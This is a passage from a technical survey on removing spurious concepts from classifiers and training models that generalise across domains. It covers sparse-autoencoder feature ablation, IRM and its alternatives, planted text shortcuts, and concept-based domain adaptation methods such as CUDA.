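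Sparse autoencoders provide a finer division, with thousands of features in place of 50 concepts. In SHIFT, a method from 2024, a person looks at the features that most influence a classifier and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure to compare different kinds of autoencoder. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. For each feature of the autoencoder they computed

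influence = (d · w) × (a₁ − a₀)

where d is the direction that the feature adds to the representation, w is the classifier's weight vector, and a₁ and a₀ are the feature's average activations in the two classes. A language model read examples of text that activate the most influential features and marked those unrelated to the professions. The researchers set these features to zero and tested the classifier on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession.

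The score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves. If the biased classifier is 60% accurate on the balanced biographies, the edited one 80%, and one trained directly on balanced data 95%, the score is (80 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.57. Editing improved the biased classifiers for both language models tested. Two newer types of autoencoder, TopK and JumpReLU, did clearly better than the standard type, and autoencoders with 20 to 100 features active at a time gave the best results.

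The training data in this experiment contained no male nurses or female professors. JSE and Group DRO could not have worked because they need examples from every group, and comparing subsets of the biographies would not have helped either. SHIFT can still work because its autoencoder learns features from general text, in which gender and profession vary separately, and a person or a language model decides which features belong to the task. The language model's judgements agreed only moderately with a human's, scoring 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

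The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its seed, the random numbers used to start its training. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether deleting a feature has the same effect in autoencoders trained with different seeds. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings, on layers of the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired each sampled feature with its closest counterpart in each of the other four autoencoders, then deleted the two features separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

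Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs or replaced the second autoencoder with one whose directions were random, so chance does not explain the passes. An analyst who deletes one feature for "water" may therefore be unable to reproduce the edit with a newly trained autoencoder. Comparing what the two features add to the edited layer is a check that takes little compute. In Li's tests, it mispredicted the outcome for at most 1.3% of the pairs in a setting, compared with 3.4% for a check that used only the features' directions.

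Li's result concerns single features, whereas Karvonen and colleagues deleted up to 50 at once. A group of features might be more stable than its members, since one autoencoder may use several features to represent what another represents with one. Li also trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 photographs, and more data might make the features more consistent.

### Penalising a direction instead of deleting it

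An analyst can also retrain the network so that it makes less use of a CAV. The usual way is to add a penalty to the training loss:

loss + λ (v · ∇f(z))²

Here f(z) is the score for a class, and its gradient ∇f(z) describes how the score responds to a small change in each entry of z. The product of the gradient with v gives the response to a small step along the CAV. The TCAV score is based on the sign of this same quantity. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is averaged over the training examples.

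If f is a linear final layer with weights w, the gradient is w and the penalty becomes λ(w·v)². A large λ then forces w to be perpendicular to v. In the bird example, a CAV of (0.8, 1) leads to weights proportional to (1, −0.8), so the classifier treats water as evidence for a landbird, as it did after projection. A CAV of (0, 1) leads to (1, 0), which is correct. Any error in the CAV therefore carries over to the penalty, and as the previous section showed, a CAV can pass the usual accuracy check while mostly tracking something other than the concept.

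The penalty is more flexible than projection. A moderate λ lets the network keep using a direction that contains some genuine information, and the analyst can apply the penalty at a middle layer and retrain the layers above it. But the penalty controls only how the network's score responds to small steps along the direction. A nonlinear network can keep its score flat around each training example and still give very different scores to photographs with and without water.

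### Removing a concept from a bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck model, the concept may already have a named score, such as "water background". The analyst can then delete that score and retrain the label predictor on the others, but this can backfire.

Deleting a spurious concept can make the model depend on it more. Suppose the score named "webbed feet" equals y + 0.5c, because the network that computes it also responds to water. While the water score is available, the label predictor can subtract half of it and recover y. Once the analyst deletes the water score, the predictor can no longer make this correction, and water influences the prediction through "webbed feet".

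The analyst therefore also needs to retrain the part of the model that computes the scores. The deleted score can still help, because it indicates which training images probably contain water. The analyst can use these estimates in place of group labels and give more weight to images of waterbirds without water, or create more of them. But if the water score also responds to waterbirds themselves, many images of waterbirds on land will be wrongly grouped with those that contain water, and the retraining will miss the images that would help most.

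## Training one classifier to be right in every domain

Most removal methods in the previous section need concept labels or a person who can name the concept. Other methods act during training and need only a domain label for each example. IRM is the best known of these.

### From the IRM principle to a penalty

IRM treats a classifier as a representation Φ followed by a final classifier w. If Rₑ is the average loss in domain e, the objective has two levels:

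minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

such that, in every domain e, no other final classifier on Φ has a lower loss than w

Colored MNIST illustrates what the second line excludes. Suppose Φ is a single feature, such as colour, with the value 1 or −1. If the feature agrees with the label at rate p, the best logistic classifier multiplies the feature by the log-odds of agreement, log(p/(1 − p)).

| Feature | Best weight in domain 1 | Best weight in domain 2 |
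|---|---|---|
| Colour (80% and 90% agreement) | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Shape (75% in both) | 1.10 | 1.10 |

No single weight on colour is best in both domains, so colour violates the constraint. Shape satisfies it but gives a higher training loss. A representation that is zero for every image also satisfies it, because all weights then perform equally well. Only the loss in the first line penalises this useless solution.

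Solving the problem directly is impractical, since every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best w in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues turn it into an ordinary training loss in four steps:

1. They replace the constraint with a penalty on how far w is from the best final classifier in each domain. A number λ sets the strength of the penalty.
2. They choose how to measure that distance. Subtracting one set of weights from the other fails. If Φ contains a spurious feature at a hundredth of its normal size, the best classifier multiplies its weight by a hundred to compensate, so the distance grows as the feature shrinks and drops to zero only when the feature is gone. They use the slope of the loss with respect to w instead, which falls smoothly to zero.
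3. They fix w. Otherwise training could shrink Φ and enlarge w by the same factor, which reduces the penalty without changing any prediction.
4. They set w to the number 1 and let Φ output the class score itself. For linear models, they prove that a single number is enough.

The result is IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ

The slope is zero if multiplying all the scores by slightly more or less than 1 would not reduce the loss in that domain. For a colour score of s or −s, it equals s(σ(s) − p), where σ(s) is the probability that the classifier assigns to its answer. ERM's compromise on colour is s = 1.73, which corresponds to 85% confidence. The slope is then 0.087 in domain 1, where the classifier is overconfident, and −0.087 in domain 2, where it is underconfident. The squares of these slopes add up to 0.015. Colour's losses in the two domains add up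 to 0.85 and shape's to 1.12, so shape has the lower total once λ exceeds about 19. A network can also mix the two features, so this figure only illustrates the trade-off.

Arjovsky and colleagues' network, trained with IRMv1, was 70.8% accurate on the training domains and 66.9% accurate on the test domain, where ERM had reached 17.1%. A classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75%. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy on the test domain but chose ERM's arbitrarily, which favours IRM.

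### What the alternatives equalise

Several other objectives use the same domain labels but compare something else.

| Method | What it equalises | Labels it needs | When it keeps a spurious concept | When it discards a useful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | The best final classifier | Class, domain | Its link to the label barely varies | Disease rates or similar proportions vary |
| V-REx | The loss | Class, domain | It gives equal losses everywhere | Some domains are noisier |
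| CORAL, adversarial alignment | The distribution of the representation | Domain; class in at least one domain | It is equally common everywhere | It is more common in some domains |
| Group DRO | Nothing directly; it lowers the worst loss | Class, group | The groups are domains that share the bias | A small or noisy group dominates |

V-REx (Krueger et al., 2020) adds the variance of the domains' losses to the training loss. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) lists it among several variations on IRM. V-REx works on Colored MNIST, where the colour rule has a loss of 0.51 in one domain and 0.34 in the other, while the shape rule has a loss of 0.56 in both.

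An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how V-REx can go wrong. A variable X₁ causes Y with noise of variance σ², and Y causes X₂ with noise of variance 1. The training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Predicting Y from its cause X₁ gives a squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Predicting Y to be X₂ gives an error of 1 in both, so V-REx selects X₂, although a new domain could change how Y affects it. IRM rejects X₂ because the best weight on it differs between the domains, at 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other. The same problem could arise between two hospitals if one made more diagnostic mistakes.

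CORAL and adversarial alignment make representations from different domains similar. CORAL matches the covariances of the features. Adversarial alignment trains one network to predict the domain from the representation, and trains the network that produces the representation to make those predictions fail. Neither comparison uses class labels, so both methods can use unlabeled examples. But in Colored MNIST about half the images are red in every domain, so a representation that contains only colour already matches across domains. The methods can also remove genuine signs of a disease that is common in one hospital's collection and rare in another's, because those signs help identify the hospital.

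Matching the representations across domains separately within each class would solve Colored MNIST, because among images with the same label, the mix of colours differs between domains but the mix of shapes does not. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this solution depends on every domain containing the same mix of digits. If one domain had more sevens, matching within each class would penalise a feature that recognises sevens.

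What a classifier learns under Group DRO depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are the two training domains of Colored MNIST, the classifier still relies on colour, because even in domain 1, where colour is least accurate, it is right 80% of the time and shape only 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimising the worst domain's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the domains' losses. No weighting of these two domains favours shape. If the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule is always wrong in two of them, so the classifier learns to use shape. Defining the groups this way requires a colour label for every training image.

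### Planted shortcuts in text

The November 2026 study by Grunenwald and colleagues is the most detailed recent test of IRM on text. They trained a linear classifier on the outputs of a frozen DistilBERT, so ERM and IRMv1 adjusted the same weights and differed only in the loss.

They planted shortcuts in three datasets: Amazon book reviews (helpful or not), AG News articles (four topics), and IMDB plot descriptions (thriller or romance). The shortcuts arose through the three mechanisms described in the first section:

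- **Label-generated:** the label determined a meaningless word, such as "moon" or "sun", which the researchers inserted throughout the text. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported that variable 1% of the time in one domain and 10% in the other.
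- **Selection:** the researchers inserted nothing, but chose texts so that the label agreed with an existing property in 70% or 90% of cases. The property was the star rating for Amazon and the length of the text for the other two datasets.

The test data reversed each shortcut completely. The table shows accuracy on that data, then how much accuracy IRM lost on data like the training set.

| Mechanism | Dataset | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed | IRM's loss in distribution |
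|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 11.7% | 67.2% | 5.6 points |
| Label-generated | AG News | 41.7% | 79.8% | 4.1 |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 14.7% | 72.8% | 2.2 |
| Confounding | Amazon | 50.1% | 63.8% | 3.6 |
| Confounding | AG News | 24.4% | 69.9% | 11.7 |
| Confounding | IMDB | 62.2% | 69.1% | 2.2 |
| Selection | Amazon | 54.4% | 72.1% | 5.5 |
| Selection | AG News | 75.6% | 83.6% | 4.5 |
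| Selection | IMDB | 20.9% | 70.1% | 7.8 |

IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points on the reversed data and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on in-distribution data. A complete reversal is the worst case, so IRM would gain less where a shortcut only weakens.

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap in the shortcut's strength between training domains while keeping its average strength fixed. IRM needs some gap because it works by comparing domains, but small gaps were often enough for it to start discarding the shortcut. Its accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed tended to rise as the gap widened.

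Label noise also affected the results, because it makes the genuine signal less reliable and the shortcut more useful by comparison. On AG News with label-generated words, raising the noise from 0% to 25% lowered ERM's accuracy on reversed data from 80.7% to 30.9%, while IRM's accuracy with λ = 100 rose from 73.3% to 80.5%. IRM was less accurate than ERM when the labels were clean, because the shortcut then offered ERM little benefit.

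The confounding results are less secure than they look in the table. In a separate search for the best λ, ERM beat IRM under confounding on every dataset, at every noise level and for all four penalties. On AG News with 20% noise, for example, ERM reached 81.4% and IRM between 77.0% and 78.3%. Grunenwald and colleagues do not explain why the main tests gave the opposite result. They also chose λ = 100 based on accuracy on reversed data, which an analyst with a new problem would not have.

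### Gender, actors' names and comment length

Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. The first used biographies from Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000, and trained a classifier to tell apart two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female. The share of people with the typical gender for their profession was 99% in one training domain, 80% in the other, and 0% in the test data. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, ERM was 43.4% accurate and IRM was 78.8% accurate.

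IRM helped more when the professions were hard to tell apart. For the five most similar pairs, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3%, and for the five least similar from 58.4% to 85.3%. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM's accuracy was 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing but well above ERM's 8.4%. These runs used λ = 1,000 and flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender competitive with the text about people's work as a predictor. In a single run with six professions, ERM reached 70.6% on reversed data, so classifiers rely less on gender when the text separates the classes well.

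The second experiment inserted actors' names into film reviews, usually "Morgan Freeman" in positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" in negative ones. The name matched the label every time in one domain and 85% of the time in the other, but only 5% of reviews contained an inserted name. Each test review appeared without a name, with a fitting name and with a misleading one. The last two columns show by how many points the misleading name lowered accuracy.

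| Method | Overall accuracy | Cost on negative reviews | Cost on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A stronger penalty reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by the shortcut, but eventually lowered overall accuracy too. At λ = 100, the classifier overcorrected, much as LEACE did with water backgrounds, and recognised positive reviews better when they contained "Adam Sandler" than when they contained no name. The average drop of 4.9 points doesn't show this overcorrection because the errors on positive and negative reviews partly cancel. The best penalty depends on how common the shortcut is. When 25% of reviews contained a name, λ = 50 cut the average drop from 29.1 to 11.5 points and slightly improved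 overall accuracy.

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020) tested IRM on a shortcut harder to detect in the text. Their classifier judged whether online comments were toxic. Mentions of a demographic group coincided with toxicity 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% at test. IRM raised test accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% for comments about Black people, from 48.6% to 57.0% for Muslims and from 55.7% to 60.5% for LGBTQ people. It made no real difference for comments about neurodiverse people. The researchers estimated that a classifier that didn't use the shortcut would reach about 80% accuracy.

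They also found that IRM relied on the length of the comment instead. Length predicted toxicity equally well in both training domains, so IRM did not reject it, even though length does not make a comment toxic.

In all these experiments, the people who built the domains already knew the shortcut, varied its strength between domains and kept the class proportions equal. The experiments are therefore good tests of the objective but weak evidence about naturally occurring domains, such as different hospitals or websites. A linear classifier on a frozen encoder's features also has few ways to satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut, whereas a network that can change its representation has many.

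### Why a low penalty does not guarantee invariance

The full IRM constraint is stricter than the IRMv1 penalty. It requires examples with the same score to have the same average label in every domain. The penalty is a single number per domain that measures only whether rescaling all the scores would reduce the loss there.

Kamath and colleagues found a version of Colored MNIST where this difference matters. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. They reduced each image to these two features, calculated the best predictions exactly, and measured the squared-error loss in a test domain where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time.

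| Objective | Prediction when shape indicates 1 and colour −1 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.29 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does. The slope it penalises is zero for four symmetrical predictors: the constant zero, one that uses only shape, and two that mix shape and colour. One of the mixed predictors has the lowest training loss of the four, so IRMv1 selects it. More domains of the same kind don't help, because the slope changes linearly with the reliability of colour, so a predictor whose slope is zero in two domains has zero slope in all of them.

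When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. The failure was milder than in the calculation, but IRM lost the large advantage it had on the original Colored MNIST.

Rosenfeld and colleagues raise a different objection, which also applies to V-REx and similar methods. For linear models, they prove that IRM can fail when there are too few domains. For nonlinear models, they construct a representation that removes the spurious features from inputs similar to the training data and keeps them everywhere else. A classifier using this representation matches the ideal invariant classifier on nearly all training examples, and its penalty is almost zero. In a sufficiently different domain it behaves like ERM, and if the spurious links reverse strongly enough, it is wrong about 97% of the time or more.

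This proves that such a classifier exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training a network will find it. Still, the objective does little to steer training away from it. The tests by Grunenwald and colleagues can't show whether training would find it, because they use a linear classifier on frozen features, which cannot switch between rules depending on the input.

Several replies change the training objective. In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues added an information bottleneck, a further penalty on how much information the representation carries. If the genuine features already determine the label, dropping colour reduces this penalty without lowering accuracy. In the original Colored MNIST, where shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, colour does improve accuracy, so removing it still depends on the invariance penalty. Grunenwald and colleagues note that the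 guarantees in this line of work need more specific assumptions, and that it is less clear whether they apply to modern language models.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a condition called MRI, which compares the average score of each class across domains. It enforces the condition with an augmented Lagrangian, a method that adjusts the strength of each constraint during training. On one version of Colored MNIST, the test loss was 1.44 for ERM, 0.69 for IRMv1 and 0.64 for MRI, compared with 0.58 for a model that could not use colour. IRMv1 did no better than always answering 50%, which also gives a loss of 0.69.

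Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, wrote in December 2026 that there had been limited evidence that IRM is better than ERM. He thinks this is because a class label supplies only a few bits of information per example, so many rules fit the data, and because the two-level problem is hard enough to require approximations such as IRMv1.

### Adding a little unlabeled target data

An analyst who knows where the classifier will be used can often collect some unlabeled examples from there. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine these with labeled data from several source domains:

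1. Train an ordinary network on all the source data and keep its representation.
2. For each source, fit a separate logistic regression on that representation.
3. Give each unlabeled target example a provisional label by taking a weighted average of the sources' predicted probabilities.
4. Train the final classifier on these labels while repeatedly making its task harder. The weights move towards the sources it fits worst, and each representation moves a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.

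Two limits, ε₂ on the weights and ε₁ on the representations, control how hard the task becomes. If the sources disagree about an example, a confident prediction can have a large loss under some weighting, so the method favours features on which the sources agree.

The researchers tested the method on datasets with spurious concepts, using three of the four groups as the source and the remaining group as the target. For Waterbirds, the target was the 56 waterbirds on land. The table shows accuracy on the target group.

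| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial alignment | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Group DRO, source data only | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Robust method | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Robust method, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO, trained with target labels | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

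Adversarial alignment did worse than ERM on the two photograph datasets, as expected when the target and source differ in backgrounds and class proportions. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the robust method came close to Group DRO trained with target labels, but it failed on Colored MNIST.

These experiments provide little evidence about data from several real domains. In each one, the researchers drew ten random samples from a single source and treated them as ten sources. Such samples differ only by chance, and no weighting of them can produce a link between colour and label that none of them contains. Every example in a target group also has the same label, so a classifier that answered "waterbird" for every photograph would score 100% on the Waterbirds test. The accuracy on that group therefore needs to be read alongside the accuracy on the other three.

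### Setting the penalty and recognising a failed run

Kamath and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew a principled way to choose λ, and the later experiments still chose it by trial and error. Values don't transfer between problems. The most accurate setting was λ = 10 for actors' names in 5% of reviews, while λ was 1,000 for the biographies. One reason is that the penalty depends on the square of the gap between domains. If colour agreed with the label 82.5% and 87.5% of the time in the two Colored MNIST domains, instead of 80% and 90%, the penalty on the colour rule would be a quarter as large, and the threshold for λ would rise from about 19 to about 74.

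Accuracy on the training domains can't guide the choice of λ, because it is normally highest at λ = 0. An analyst with three or more domains can train on all but one, measure accuracy on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. Kim, Jo and colleagues used this kind of tuning for the second robust row in the table, where the results were 3 to 9 points lower than with tuning on ten labeled target examples per class. With only two domains, leaving one out gives IRM a single training domain and nothing to compare it with. The analyst then needs a small labeled sample in which the suspected shortcut is absent or reversed.

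A classifier that gives every input the same answer is the easiest failure to recognise. With two equally common classes, its loss is ln 2, or 0.69, in both training and testing, and its accuracy is 50%. With four, the loss is ln 4, or 1.39. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reports exactly 0.69 for IRMv1 with a plain penalty on all three of its classification tasks. Setting λ too high can cause this failure, particularly with small samples. When Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions in a three-domain example by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error could, the only useful invariant predictor disappeared. The remedy is to lower λ or collect more examples per domain.

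Training can also fail by reducing to ERM. A large network may memorise its training examples and classify them all with high confidence. The loss and its slope are then close to zero in every domain, whichever features the network uses. To detect this, the analyst can compute the penalty on held-out examples from each training domain. If it is much larger there than on the training examples, the network has kept the training penalty low by memorising.

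Even when the penalty is small on held-out data, a classifier can still fail in the way Kamath and colleagues described. In their example, the slope is zero in both domains, but when colour contradicts shape, the label follows shape 69% of the time in one domain and 75% in the other. A stricter check is to sort held-out examples by score and compare how often the label is 1 among examples with similar scores in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted this for Colored MNIST and found that IRM's curves for the domains were closer together than ERM's but still differed at extreme scores, where there were few examples.

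To test a suspected concept, the analyst can add it to some inputs and measure the change in accuracy for each class separately. This would reveal the overcorrection in the actor-name test. None of these checks would have flagged comment length, because it was equally predictive in both training domains. Somebody had to find it by looking at what the classifier was using.

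## Learning concepts that mean the same in every domain

The comment classifier in the previous section relied on length, and nobody could tell from its training loss. A concept bottleneck model makes such reliance easier to find because it predicts from a list of named scores. But the scores help in a new domain only if they measure the same things there.

### Two ways a concept can fail to carry over

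A bottleneck model trained on photographs can misclassify sketches for two reasons. Its concept detector may make mistakes, for example because the "beak" score depends on textures that a pencil drawing lacks. The concept may also relate to the label differently in sketches, which can cause errors even when the detector is correct.

Suppose half the birds in each domain are waterbirds. One classifier uses only webbed feet, and another uses only water in the background. Both concepts agree with the label in 90% of the photographs. In the sketches, webbed feet still agree with the label 90% of the time, but water agrees only 20% of the time. Each classifier detects its concept perfectly in the photographs and correctly in a random 70% of the sketches.

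| Concept used | Agreement with label in sketches | Accuracy on sketches, faulty detector | Accuracy on sketches, repaired detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 90% | 66% | 90% |
| Water background | 20% | 38% | 20% |

The first classifier is right when the concept and the detector are both right or both wrong, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Repairing its detector raises accuracy by 24 points. The same repair lowers the water classifier's accuracy by 18 points, because its predictions now depend more closely on a misleading concept. An analyst still has to deal with the changed link between water and the label, either by dropping the water score or by training the label predictor on the concept scores with a method such as IRM.

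### How CUDA aligns concepts

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, address mainly the detector. Their method, CUDA, needs a source domain with class and concept labels, and unlabeled images from a target domain. It processes each image as follows:

1. A pretrained network extracts features. For each concept i, a further layer computes two vectors, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent".
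2. A small network computes the probability ĉ that the concept is present.
3. The concept's embedding is the mixture ĉv⁺ + (1 − ĉ)v⁻.
4. A predictor computes the class from the embeddings of all the concepts.
5. A discriminator tries to tell from the same embeddings whether the image comes from the source or the target.

Training alternates between two steps. The discriminator first minimises its own loss, L_d. The rest of the network then minimises

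L_class + λ_c L_concept − λ_d min(L_d, τ)

The first two terms use the source labels. The third is adversarial alignment, as in the previous section, but it rewards embeddings that raise the discriminator's loss only until that loss reaches the relaxation threshold τ.

With domains of equal size, a discriminator that can only guess has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and ln 2 when they don't overlap. Xu and colleagues prove that with an ideal discriminator, the capped term is optimal when the divergence between source and target embeddings equals ln 2 − τ. They state the result as an equality, but the capped term has the same value for every smaller divergence, so the cap allows the domains to differ but doesn't require it.

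### Why exact alignment causes errors

A concept can be more common in one domain than in another. In an example from Xu and colleagues, birds whose main colour is brown make up 19% of the source and 17% of the target. Exact alignment forces the detector to find brown birds equally often in both, so it has to mislabel some birds.

Suppose a concept has frequency p in the source and q in the target, and the detector marks it as present at the same rate r in both. Its error rate is then at least |r − p| in the source and |r − q| in the target, so the sum of the two is at least |p − q|. This minimum is 2 percentage points for brown birds, but 30 for a concept present in 40% of source images and 10% of target images.

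To support the cap, Xu and colleagues plot the predicted distributions of two selected concepts, which were closer to the true distributions with relaxation than without it. But their settings make it doubtful that relaxation explains all of CUDA's success. In five of their nine tasks, they set τ to 0.7, which is above ln 2. An ideal discriminator's loss never exceeds ln 2, so it never reaches this threshold and training still rewards exact alignment.

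### What the error bound leaves out

The design of CUDA follows from an upper limit on the target error of a predictor h:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + η + R · E‖ĉ − c‖

ε_S(h) is the error on the source when the embeddings use the true concepts c. The distance d measures how far these source embeddings differ from the target embeddings. The last term is the average error of the predicted concepts ĉ on the source, multiplied by a constant R. CUDA's three losses reduce these three terms, and the cap accepts a slightly larger d in exchange for more accurate concepts.

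The remaining term, η, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best single predictor for both domains. CUDA can't measure η because it has no target labels. In the invented example with repaired detectors, a picture with water shows a waterbird with probability 0.9 in photographs and 0.2 in sketches. The errors of any single estimate of that probability add up to at least 0.7 across the two domains, and the same holds for pictures without water, so η is 0.7 for the water classifier. It is 0 for webbed feet. The discriminator can't detect the problem either, because half the pictures in each domain contain water.

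One of the proofs also assumes that each class is equally common in the source and target domains. The chest X-ray collections described earlier would violate this assumption.

### Results on birds, digits and skin

Xu and colleagues tested CUDA on three kinds of images:

- **Birds.** In the two-class task, every source waterbird is on water and every source landbird on land, and the target reverses this. Two harder tasks ask for one of 200 species.
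- **Digits.** The domains are collections of handwritten digits and house numbers. The 11 concepts are shapes such as "ring" and "wedge", which GPT-4 proposed and people then screened.
- **Skin conditions.** Two dermatologists chose the 48 concepts. The domains are groups of skin tones, numbered I to VI.

The table shows classification accuracy on the target. The middle column gives the best of five adaptation methods that don't use concepts.

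| Source → target | Ordinary CBM | Best method without concepts | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 2 classes | 74.8% | 56.0% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, 200 species | 63.9% | 79.9% | 75.9% |
| Original bird photographs → reversed backgrounds, 200 species | 63.9% | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M (coloured backgrounds) | 49.7% | 66.0% | 95.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) → MNIST | 65.0% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
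| MNIST → USPS (postal digits) | 61.8% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| Skin tones I–II → III–IV | 72.4% | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Skin tones III–IV → V–VI | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.6% |
| Skin tones III–IV → I–II | 70.5% | 75.0% | 76.5% |

On MNIST-M, CUDA detected concepts more accurately than the ordinary CBM, getting 98.5% of them right on the target domain compared with 86.3%. A digit's shape determines its label in every domain, so accurate concepts were enough to predict the label.

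On two-class Waterbirds, CUDA raised concept accuracy only from the ordinary CBM's 93.6% to 94.6%, but class accuracy rose by 18 points. The CBM's label predictor must have used something besides the concepts, most likely traces of the background in the concept scores. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds in this dataset, so reversing the backgrounds probably made water more common in the target, a difference the discriminator could detect.

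CUDA was 4 to 5 points behind the best conventional method on the species tasks, and its lead on skin conditions was at most 2.5 points. The ordinary CBM was easy to beat on the skin tasks. Its accuracy on each one was the same in every run, which suggests that it gave the same answer for every image.

Simply adding a concept layer to a conventional adaptation method didn't work. On two-class Waterbirds, that combination predicted 85.4% of the concepts correctly and reached 66.8% class accuracy, both lower than the unadapted CBM's results.

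### Holding unnamed concepts in place

CUDA needs concept labels for its source images. The method in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) does not, but it needs a small number of class-labeled images from the target domain. It builds on the self-explaining neural network, a 2018 design that learns its own concepts while learning the task. The paper reports that such networks often find different concepts in images of the same class, and that the concepts shift further in a new domain.

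In their architecture, a network F computes the concept scores for an image x, and a network H computes how relevant each score is. The prediction is

ŷ = ω₁ A(F(x) ⊙ H(x)) + ω₂ T(F(x))

where ⊙ multiplies each score by its relevance, and A and T are small networks. T pushes F towards concepts that help predict the label. It also bypasses the relevance scores, which therefore explain only part of the prediction. A decoder has to reconstruct the image from F(x), so the concepts can't discard too much, and a penalty keeps most scores near zero.

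Two further losses stabilise the concepts. The first is contrastive. It compares the scores e of an image with the scores e⁺ of an altered copy and the scores e⁻ of altered copies of another image:

−log [ exp(s(e, e⁺)/t) / Σ exp(s(e, e⁻)/t) ]

Here s measures similarity, and t sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar scores. The loss is low when altered copies of one image get similar scores and different images get different ones. The network learns to ignore only what the alterations change. Rotating a photograph of a gull also rotates the sea, so this loss does not train the network to ignore the sea.

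The second loss uses a prototype for each class c, a reference set of scores that training updates at every step:

C_c ← μ × (source average for c) + (1 − μ) × (target average for c)

A penalty pulls each image's scores towards the prototype of its class. Suppose one score for "cup" averages 0.9 in photographs and 0.5 in sketches. With μ = 0.75 the prototype is 0.8, and training moves the average in both domains towards it. If cups stand on tables in the photographs and on blank paper in the sketches, the model can easily reduce the penalty by ignoring the table. But the table can become part of the prototype if it appears in both domains. The penalty may also erase real variety within a class, such as whether a bird is flying or swimming.

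On four datasets, Sinha and colleagues' method produced more overlap between the concepts of images in the same class, and better accuracy in the target domain, than earlier self-explaining networks. A year later, in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) still listed inconsistent concepts among the main weaknesses of networks that learn their own concepts, and gave the prototype method as the remedy. They also note that people have to guess what an unlabeled concept means from example images. CUDA, published the same year, instead uses named concepts in the source domain and no labels at all in the target domain.

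### The same topic in different words

In text, a detector can fail because sources use different words for the same topic. Sobhani, Feder and Blei (2024) address this in *Multi-Environment Topic Models* by giving each topic k a global weight β_k for each word and a correction γ_k for each source. The probability of a word depends on their sum. In political advertisements, the topic "US military" had global words such as "veterans" and "troops". The corrections added "terror" and "freedom" in Republican-leaning regions, and "home" and "stay" in Democratic-leaning ones.

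Their model assumes that few words need a correction and keeps the other corrections near zero. Removing this assumption made its predictions of new text much worse. The full model predicted text from both familiar and unfamiliar sources better than the topic models they compared it with. A classifier that uses only the global part has less opportunity to treat a source's vocabulary as evidence for the label.

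### When several domains identify the stable part

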